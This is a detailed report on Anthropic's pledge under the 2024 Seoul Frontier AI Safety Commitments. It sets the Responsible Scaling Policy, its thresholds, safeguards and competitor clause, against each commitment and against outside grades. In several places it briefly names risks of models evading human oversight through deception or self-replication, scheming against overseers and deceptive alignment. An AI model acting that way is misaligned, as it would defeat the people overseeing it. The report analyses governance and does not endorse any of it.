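# Anthropic's Pledge Under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

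## May 2024: what Anthropic signed in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also known as the Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge by AI companies to manage the most severe risks from their models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed, including Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France would host in February 2025. A safety framework explains how a company will assess severe risks from its models, what limits it sets and what it will do when a model reaches them.

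The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the other fifteen signatories. Eight were American: Amazon, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The rest were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the UK government added more names to its official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to twenty.

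Seoul was the second summit in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the Seoul commitments were inspired by safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Anthropic was therefore partly signing a more general version of its own policy.

### The policy Anthropic already had

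That policy was the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first frontier safety policy from any company. Anthropic wrote it with advice from ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR.

The policy covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as events on the scale of "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic expected such events to come either from people misusing a model, for instance to build weapons, or from a model acting on its own against its makers' intent.

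The policy centred on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level set out the safeguards needed for models of a given ability. ASL-1 covered systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but the information was too unreliable, or too easy to find with a search engine, to matter much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

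The company specified two kinds of safeguard for ASL-3 models. Before training such a model, it would secure the weights (the learned numbers a thief could copy to run the model) well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them. It would deploy the model only if leading experts attacked the protected system and failed to extract information that would significantly help cause a catastrophe.

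The pause commitment gave the ladder its force. Anthropic promised to stop scaling, or to delay deployment, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for the level in question. Staff would test a model every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. They would set the tests to trigger somewhat below the level of real danger. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, training would stop while staff analysed the risk. If the model had already passed the next level, they would lock down access to its weights and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

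The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening the restrictions, in consultation with governments. More ordinary changes needed its board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the board.

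### The undertaking to publish

The pledge consists of a preamble, eight numbered commitments under three outcomes, and a few definitions in footnotes. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the official text from an archived copy. In the preamble, the signatories undertake to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, in line with the eight commitments, and to show how they have done so by each publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the French summit. The framework is evidence of the promised conduct, so a company that published one on time and then ignored it would still have broken the pledge.

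Thirteen of the sixteen signatories still had to write a framework before the deadline. The UK government wrote in its announcement that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", and repeated the qualification a day later in its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Anthropic's RSP had already been in effect for eight months, so the open question for Anthropic was whether the RSP met the eight commitments, and whether later versions would.

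Because the science was still developing, the preamble allows the signatories' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve, provided that they announce the changes publicly and give reasons. It is unclear how much this lets a company change. On a narrow reading, a company may improve its tests or redraw its thresholds, but the eight commitments stand. On a wide reading, the commitments are themselves the "approaches", and only the three outcomes are fixed. The wording leans towards the wide reading, but the preamble allows for change because the science is developing, a reason that would poorly fit a change made under commercial pressure.

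The signatories also affirmed existing good practices outside the numbered commitments. These include red-teaming their models (attacking them to find weaknesses), protecting unreleased weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

### Managing risk: Commitments I to V

The first outcome is that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". It takes up five of the eight commitments.

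Under Commitment I, signatories assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives. They must do so before deployment, but need only assess risks before and during training, and consider results from independent evaluators and governments, "as appropriate". Anthropic was well placed to meet this commitment because its RSP already provided for tests during training. On the day of the announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who followed the safety practices of AI companies, compared the signatories' practices with each paragraph of the commitments in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024). He described his comments as quick and based on public information. He thought that Anthropic and Google were doing good risk assessment for dangerous capabilities, but that no company was properly sharing models with outside evaluators before release.

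Commitment II requires signatories to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They must also assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is. The text uses "will" for these main duties and "should" for a set of softer expectations. Companies should take input from trusted actors, including their home governments (for Anthropic, the United States), and align the thresholds with international agreements. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

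A footnote lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment setting or other relevant factors. It ends with a condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This is the closest the pledge comes to a test that an outsider could apply. A threshold so vague that nobody could tell whether a model had crossed it would fail. But the pledge does not specify who should be able to make the assessment, so a threshold that only the company's own staff could check would arguably pass.

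*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), written soon after the summit, distinguishes capability thresholds from limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept. Companies had increasingly chosen capability thresholds, as Anthropic did in its RSP, but the paper objects that nobody had shown that these keep risk at an acceptable level. A test can show that a model gives real help with a biological weapon without showing how likely an attack then becomes or what likelihood is too high. However, capability is far easier to measure, which helps with the footnote's condition. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic had mostly turned its ASL-3 threshold into concrete tests, while OpenAI and Google had not done this for theirs.

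The pledge does not define a severe risk. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union gave examples the next day, when they agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own. According to the UK government's summary, their statement mentioned models that meaningfully help non-state groups to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that can evade human oversight through deception or by replicating themselves. Both risks appear in some form in the 2023 RSP.

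In Commitment III, signatories promise to "articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" so that risks stay within the thresholds. The text gives changes to the system's behaviour and robust security for unreleased weights as examples, and sets no minimum standard for either. A company has therefore promised to explain its safeguards, though it decides how good they are. Anthropic had described its ASL-3 safeguards in more detail than most, but Stein-Perlman wrote that they "aren't concrete or great".

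Commitment IV covers what happens when a model meets or exceeds a threshold. Signatories commit to setting out explicit processes in advance, including that a company will continue development and deployment only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described the promise more narrowly, as "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". The commitment also covers development, so it applies to a model that a company trains and keeps for its own use.

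This was close to what Anthropic had already promised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which replaced the first RSP that October, described the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Stein-Perlman saw a real difference between the three companies with frameworks: Anthropic would implement safeguards it had specified beforehand, or pause until it had; OpenAI would pause as a "last resort"; and Google had committed to making a plan.

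Commitment IV is limited in practice because each company writes its own thresholds and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough to meet them. A signatory with very high thresholds might never come close to having to stop. The commitment is stricter than the RSP was in one respect, since it has no exception for emergencies or for the conduct of rivals. A signatory that wanted to continue past its threshold because a competitor had done so would have to rely on the preamble's allowance for evolving approaches.

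In Commitment V, signatories promise to keep investing in better assessments, better thresholds, and checks on whether safeguards still work. They also promise to contribute to emerging standards and take them into account.

### Accountability and transparency: Commitments VI to VIII

The second outcome, accountability, has only one commitment. Under Commitment VI, companies agree to adhere to the first five and to maintain internal governance with assigned roles and enough resources. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Officer, who reported each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust on how the policy was working.

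Commitments VII and VIII belong to the third outcome, that a company's approach be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". Under Commitment VII, signatories tell the public how they are implementing everything above. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The first exception is easy to defend, as a full report on how a model helps with a pathogen could itself help someone trying to cause harm. The commercial exception is looser, and each company decides for itself what to withhold under it. Companies should still share more detail on what they withhold with trusted actors such as their home governments, but again only "as appropriate". Anthropic had made a similarly qualified promise in the RSP, to publish the results of its evaluations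 after deployment "where possible".

Under Commitment VIII, signatories agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. A company that involved no outsiders could therefore comply by saying so. Stein-Perlman noticed this on the first day, and added that no company was yet explicitly giving such an explanation.

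### What the pledge lacked

The Seoul commitments have no legal force. They name no body to judge compliance and set no penalty for a breach. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said they would ensure "transparency and accountability", but accountability in the usual sense requires more than the text provides. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Commitments VII and VIII partly meet the first condition. Nothing in the text meets the other two, and a home government that receives confidential information gains no power to act on it.

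There was already reason to worry that voluntary promises were not enough. At Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided this access. When the magazine asked the responsible British department whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, a spokesperson said the agreements "speak for themselves".

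The case for a voluntary pledge is that it was achievable in May 2024 among companies from several continents, and that it let them revise their methods as they learned. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argued that industry buy-in is critical to governing frontier AI and that voluntary commitments are a flexible way to promote transparency. But because the pledge was voluntary, a signatory could miss the deadline without any formal consequence, and by Zhang and colleagues' count, eight of the twenty signatories did not keep the promise to publish.

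### First reactions

In the UK government's announcement, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, called the commitments "an important step forward" and said the company had prioritized rigorous policies, extensive red-teaming and work with outside experts. He did not mention the RSP by name, whereas OpenAI's representative named its Preparedness Framework. But the day before, Anthropic had published *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a post about its experience with the RSP, in which it said it hoped more companies would adopt their own frameworks.

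Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, particularly welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe, but said the pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, said it was vital to agree internationally on "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate mitigation, and was excited that so many parties had agreed to set them out. Both comments appeared in the government's press release, which was unlikely to include harsh criticism, and Barnes's organisation had helped Anthropic write its policy.

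Stein-Perlman had no such ties to the announcement and was more divided. Part of him thought it "the best possible commitment short of all committing to a specific RSP". But he regretted that the text contained nothing on alignment (whether a model's aims match those of its makers) or on models that scheme against their overseers, and nothing specific on the risks of a company using its own models internally to develop AI. He also doubted that most signatories employed the people needed to write a good framework. He worried more that hardly anyone was checking what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them, so a company could publish a nearly meaningless one and people might not notice.

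## May 2024 to February 2025: the Responsible Scaling Policy offered as fulfilment

*Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 20 May 2024, condensed the policy into five high-level commitments. Anthropic would name "red line capabilities", meaning abilities too dangerous for a model under its existing ASL-2 safeguards. It would test for them and, if it could not show that a model lacked them, act as if the model had them. It would build ASL-3 safeguards for such models, and pause training or deployment if necessary until it could apply them. Before starting any work that required ASL-3, it would publish the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Finally, it would set up checks on whether staff were carrying out the policy, including validation of its safeguards in public or by disinterested experts.

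The post mentions the coming Seoul summit but not the pledge that Anthropic signed there, although the wording of the two is close. Anthropic wrote that it had tried to specify in advance the test results that indicate "an intolerable level of risk when left unmitigated". Under Commitment II, announced the next day, companies are to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies had presumably seen drafts by then, so it is unclear who took the wording from whom.

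### Version 2.0 names the pledge

RSP version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. A single sentence in its introduction says that the policy "helps satisfy" both the Seoul commitments and the voluntary commitments Anthropic made to the White House in 2023. This is a modest claim, and Anthropic did not specify which passage of the policy answered which commitment. The blog post that launched the new version, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), does not mention Seoul.

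In the new version, "ASL" referred only to safeguards, whereas it had previously referred to both models and the safeguards around them. Capability thresholds determined when Anthropic had to strengthen its protections, and the "required safeguards" for each threshold specified what it had to put in place. A change log listed the main differences from version 1.0 and gave reasons for them, as companies are expected to do under the preamble to the Seoul commitments when their approach changes.

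Anthropic also disclosed that it had not fully followed version 1.0. In its first compliance review, it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its placeholder tests. Some tests also left out standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better compliance tracking.

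### The policy against the eight commitments

The table compares version 2.0, as Anthropic published it, with the Seoul text reproduced by AGORA. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Commitment | What RSP 2.0 provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | A full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements | Whether outsiders test a given model; Anthropic uses their findings "when available" |
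| II. Set thresholds | Thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, with a short account of how Anthropic chose them | The exact CBRN abilities, which are confidential; any threshold for cyberattacks or deception |
| III. Explain mitigations | Seven criteria for ASL-3 deployment safeguards and four for ASL-3 security | The full safeguards for automated AI research; all of ASL-4 |
| IV. Act when a model meets a threshold | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights; a pause in training comparable models | A time limit on interim measures; what happens if a rival goes ahead |
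| V. Keep investing | Re-approval of ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year; an expected 5–10% of staff in security work | Any similar figure for research on testing |
| VI. Govern internally | A Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymous reporting of breaches and practice runs for emergencies | Any veto for the board over decisions on individual models |
| VII. Inform the public | Summaries of assessments when Anthropic deploys a model | Models it keeps for itself, where it expects to inform the US government instead |
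| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Expert input on assessments; a third-party compliance review about once a year | Whether the policy's results are adequate, since the review covers procedure only |

The policy therefore addresses every commitment, though some more strongly than others, and Commitment VIII is one of the better cases. In May, Stein-Perlman had found no company that explained how outsiders took part. By October, Anthropic had promised a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its main procedures, and had shared its assessment methods with the British and American AI Safety Institutes for feedback. Anthropic added that sharing them did not amount to an endorsement by either institute.

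Commitment II is harder to judge, because its footnote calls for thresholds that can be checked. The threshold for automated AI research partly meets this requirement. A model crosses it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic put a number on the second condition, so an outsider could at least argue about whether it had been met. It estimated that the effective compute behind the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024, so two years' progress in one would be 35 squared, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase. The 35-fold figure multiplies 4.2 for larger training runs, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training, the last being an informal estimate.

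The CBRN threshold has no such figure. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with bodies such as the AI Safety Institutes. Commitment VII allows this secrecy, and it is reasonable here because a precise list of what a weapon-maker still lacks could help someone build a weapon. But the public can check only whether Anthropic followed its process for assessing the threshold, not the threshold itself.

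Version 2.0 also dropped the requirement for predefined tests. Staff now had to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from the threshold, rather than apply a fixed pass mark like the one version 1.0 set for autonomy tasks. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. That is a fair scientific reason, but the change gave up a benefit that Anthropic itself had described in May, when it wrote in *Reflections* that specifying results in advance helped to "avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards", even if the resulting thresholds were crude.

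Self-replication also stopped being a threshold. It became part of a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards, but does not automatically require ASL-3. Anthropic now believed that the abilities it had first considered did not need that standard. On deception, Anthropic named attempts by an AI system to subvert its operators' goals as a future risk, and expected to refine the policy to address it. Ministers in Seoul had mentioned both self-replication and deception as examples of severe risk. Their list did not bind the signatories, but by October Anthropic's thresholds matched it less closely than they had in May.

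The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They would inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment, but did not need the consent of either. With version 2.0, the post of Responsible Scaling Officer passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, who was also the chief science officer. This arrangement meets Commitment VI, which does not require the people in assigned roles to be independent.

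### From test to safeguard: CBRN weapons

The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons shows how the process was meant to work. Under Anthropic's definition, a model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. Staff compare what such people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. They assume these people have funding and up to a year, but start with no specialist knowledge. The baseline stays at 2023 so that the comparison includes the risk added by recent AI models.

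Anthropic does a comprehensive assessment when it trains a model with more than four times the effective compute of the last one it fully assessed. The assessment should ideally finish within about a month. Staff map the most likely routes to a catastrophe and test whether the model lacks the necessary skills. They test versions without safety training, since an attacker might steal the weights or find a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. They also informally forecast whether further improvements would change the results before the next round.

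Anthropic bears the burden of proof. A model stays under ASL-2 only if staff can show that it is far enough below the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic treats it as having crossed, even if nobody has demonstrated that it has.

The model then needs both kinds of ASL-3 safeguard. The deployment standard requires Anthropic to show through red-teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently, and to find and fix successful attacks quickly. The security standard requires it to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. State programmes that specifically target Anthropic are out of scope, as are about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic reasoned that a follow-up assessment should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm these groups could do.

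That follow-up assessment depended on thresholds for ASL-4, which did not yet exist. In May, Anthropic had promised to publish them before starting any work that required ASL-3. In October, it wrote that it was still working on the thresholds and would assess a model against them before deploying it.

If the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance. Anthropic might block some of the model's answers, use a weaker model for questions on dangerous subjects, or move the weights to an isolated network. If these measures fail, it will replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem is security, delete the weights. It will also pause training any equally or more capable model until it has met the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions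 only rarely.

This answers Commitment IV in detail and is more concrete than the pledge, which does not mention withdrawing a model already on the market or deleting one. It is weaker on timing. Commitment IV allows further development and deployment only if the company assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. Anthropic instead promised to "act promptly" to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so if it discovered late that a deployed model had crossed the threshold, customers could keep using the model while staff put the interim measures in place.

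### The competitor clause

One footnote in version 2.0 has no counterpart in the Seoul text. In it, Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

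The competitor clause was broader than version 1.0's exception for an extreme emergency, since it could apply to an ordinary commercial rival. It also departed from the logic of the CBRN threshold. For that threshold, Anthropic measured a model's help to attackers against the world of 2023 so that it would not discount the effect of recent AI models. Under the clause, however, Anthropic could treat a rival's dangerous model as a reason to count its own model as adding little risk.

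Since Commitment IV has no exception for rivals' conduct, Anthropic would have to justify the clause under another part of the pledge. Companies may base their thresholds on estimates of risk, so a company could define its threshold by the risk it adds to a world that already contains a reckless rival. But Anthropic did not define its thresholds that way. The clause leaves the capability threshold unchanged and lowers the safeguards, and in the promised acknowledgement Anthropic would concede that the overall risk was serious. Anthropic could also cite the preamble's allowance for evolving approaches. Any use of the clause would be public, since the company must publish the new version of the policy, with a log of the changes, before it takes effect. But that allowance rests on the developing science, so a competitor's conduct fits it poorly.

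The practical case for the clause is stronger than the textual one. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons, a pause by Anthropic may protect few people, and a careful developer would lose customers and influence to a careless one. But every signatory could reason the same way. If all of them had such a clause, the first company to break its promise would release the rest from theirs, which is what a joint pledge is supposed to prevent. Anthropic would also have to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, with a commercial interest in finding them inadequate.

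Publishing the clause did not break the pledge, because Anthropic had only reserved an option. On the plain reading of Commitment IV, Anthropic would have broken the pledge if it had used the clause to train or deploy a model whose risks its safeguards could not keep acceptable. Anthropic was open about the option, but it did not explain how a policy containing it could help satisfy a commitment that contained no such option.

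### The Transparency Hub

Anthropic made the link to Seoul more explicit on its website. *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (Swift, 2024) reported on 26 November 2024 that the company had put online a list of 72 promises from the previous 16 months. Anthropic's policy chief described the idea as "Walk the walk when you talk the talk". The page, earlier called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" (People of Color in Tech, 2025), later became part of the Transparency Hub.

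An archived copy of the Hub page is dated 19 November 2024, but at least some of its text must have been written later. In it, Anthropic describes the Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude at work, as already launched, although the company did not release it until the week of the Paris summit in February 2025. The current page, which Anthropic updated in July 2026, labels its oldest archive January to June 2025. The archived wording is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic described its compliance in early 2025, but weaker evidence for November 2024.

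Anthropic organised the page by subject and listed the related pledges under each heading. The Seoul commitments appear beside the RSP and under risk identification, risk assessments, information sharing and public reporting. They do not appear under cybersecurity, although Commitment III mentions security for unreleased weights. Anthropic described the page as showing how it was "meeting and working towards" its commitments, but did not separate those it had met from those it had not.

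The closest match is under risk identification, where the Seoul commitments are the only pledge listed. There Anthropic explained that models past its capability thresholds, if stored under its current safeguards, "would present intolerable levels of risk". This is the language of Commitment II, and it connects two different kinds of threshold. The Seoul commitments concern risks that stay below a threshold, while the RSP's thresholds measure ability, so a model that has crossed the CBRN threshold remains past it however well Anthropic guards it. On the Hub's wording, a dangerous ability is intolerable when combined with inadequate protection. That makes the RSP's thresholds usable under the pledge. It also makes the competitor clause harder to defend, because if a model past a threshold is intolerable under ASL-2, a rival's misconduct does not obviously make it tolerable.

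In the version dated 28 August 2025, that sentence was gone, and Anthropic wrote instead that the thresholds "correspond to different levels of required security and deployment measures". The section was still linked to Seoul alone, but it no longer described what it would mean for a model to lack those measures.

In March 2025, People of Color in Tech reported a finding by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Anthropic had deleted Biden-era commitments from the Hub. The August version lists the White House commitments again. These edits do not change what Anthropic signed in Seoul, but they make the Hub an unreliable record of how the company understood its promises.

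### The Paris summit

The deadline for publishing a framework was the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Anthropic met this requirement months early, since version 2.0 of the RSP was already in force. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by March.

Safety was less prominent at the Paris summit than in Seoul. The summit statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, emphasised the public interest and narrowing digital divides. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", a remark CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* quoted among the criticisms.

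In its statement on 11 February, Anthropic welcomed commitments from "over 16 frontier AI companies to follow safety and security plans". It described the RSP as its version of such a plan and the first policy of its kind. The statement did not name Seoul, but the reference is clear enough. Anthropic described the companies as having promised to follow their plans, which is a stronger commitment than promising only to publish them and closer to the wording of the pledge.

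Anthropic also called for governments to "enforce the transparency of these plans" and to help measure security risks, including through third-party evaluators. In *Reflections*, it had expressed hope that voluntary commitments would lead to established best practices and then to well-crafted regulation. Its request in Paris covered only transparency and measurement; it did not ask governments to set the thresholds or to stop a company that had passed its own thresholds.

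## February to December 2025: how outside trackers judged Anthropic

After the Paris deadline, several organisations graded the signatories' frameworks. Their results are hard to compare because they mix three questions: whether a company published a framework on time, whether the framework's contents meet the eight commitments, and whether the company follows it. Anthropic's record on publication is clear. On content, it came first in the two best-known sets of grades, though with low marks. Outsiders examined its conduct less systematically, and they learned much of what they knew about it from two disputes in May 2025 over changes to the RSP.

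### Who had published

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index, lists twelve companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two signatories, IBM and Samsung, are harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both as having no framework gives the eight defaulters in Zhang and colleagues' tally.

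METR counted twelve companies with published frontier AI safety policies in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements*, the same number as in March.

The index shows only that a document exists, and METR adds that listing a policy does not endorse its substance. xAI's case shows that an entry can mean little. Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI's February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders and that a more complete version followed in August, six months after the deadline. Anthropic's entry does not raise this doubt because its policy predated the pledge.

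### Grades for content

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker, published as the deadline arrived, is the assessment closest to the pledge and covers the sixteen original signatories. On 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) announced that Anthropic had received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. As the top-graded company, Anthropic was presumably among the six that had. METR's index lists frameworks from ten of the original sixteen, so at least four companies with a framework still fell short in the Midas Project's judgement.

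A company could meet every component and still earn only a B-, because the grades measured quality as well as compliance. The tracker's author told readers not to take the grades too seriously. They were one opinionated view of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. Anthropic's B- therefore combines a judgement of its policy with a partial judgement of its conduct, and readers can't separate the two from the grade alone.

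The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete. This criticism is fair in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic kept the exact CBRN abilities in RSP version 2.0 confidential and set no threshold for cyberattacks. The Midas Project also praised many companies, including Anthropic, for addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous models and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its makers' aims. That praise is somewhat generous to Anthropic, because the RSP listed cyber operations only as an ability to investigate and left deception for a later revision.

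The tracker's author also asked whether a policy full of escape clauses could fulfil a commitment. The author was criticising Meta, which had limited some security measures to what was "commercially practicable", and Google, which had written that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The competitor clause in Anthropic's RSP raises the same question as Google's caveat.

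SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, set a much higher standard. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management standards in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

The Seoul signatories did not promise to manage risk as an airline or a nuclear operator does, so a low score on this scale would not show that a company broke the pledge. The comparison with other industries is still useful, because a company can have one of the best frameworks in AI and fall short of ordinary practice elsewhere. The researchers add that the frameworks matter more as legislation begins to use them as a reference.

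The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit and prominent critic of the race to build superintelligence, asks outside reviewers to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* gave Anthropic a C+ overall, with a score of 2.64 against 2.10 for OpenAI and 1.76 for Google DeepMind. Of the seven companies graded, only these three reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks, such as help with biological attacks. But one reviewer complained that companies usually failed to explain how a test related to the risk it was meant to measure. That is a weakness under Commitment II, which asks companies to explain how they chose their thresholds.

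Anthropic's overall grade was still a C+ in December, Lee (2025) reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts*. Its safety framework also received a C+. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) ranked Anthropic first in every domain, whereas in July OpenAI had done slightly better on current harms. The institute credited Anthropic's openness about risk assessment, its comparatively well-developed framework and its spending on technical safety research, but noted that the company had got worse in some areas.

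The index does not measure compliance with the Seoul pledge. It covers current harms and gave Anthropic credit for its corporate structure and its support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, none of which has a counterpart in the eight commitments. It also grades DeepSeek, which never signed. The framework grade is the most relevant part, but it also judges quality rather than compliance. Published scores for the 2023 White House commitments concern a different pledge. The reviewers became more critical of Anthropic after this period. In July 2026 they listed it among four companies that had weakened or dropped their pause commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

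### Version 2.1 and the promise to define ASL-4

These grades don't show whether Anthropic was following its policy. The first serious test of that came on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which no earlier Anthropic model had needed. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that this was a precaution, and that the RSP allowed Anthropic to use a higher standard than it was sure a model required. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN threshold, but it could not clearly rule that out, and under the RSP's burden of proof that was enough reason to treat the model as dangerous.

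The release also drew attention to Anthropic's 2023 promise, since dropped, to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current RSP did not define ASL-4, although Anthropic had announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March, added a threshold above the existing CBRN one. A model crosses the new threshold, CBRN-4, if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic defined this as enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to approach the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Version 2.1 also split the two conditions for automated AI research into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 for replacing an entry-level researcher and AI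 R&D-5 for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

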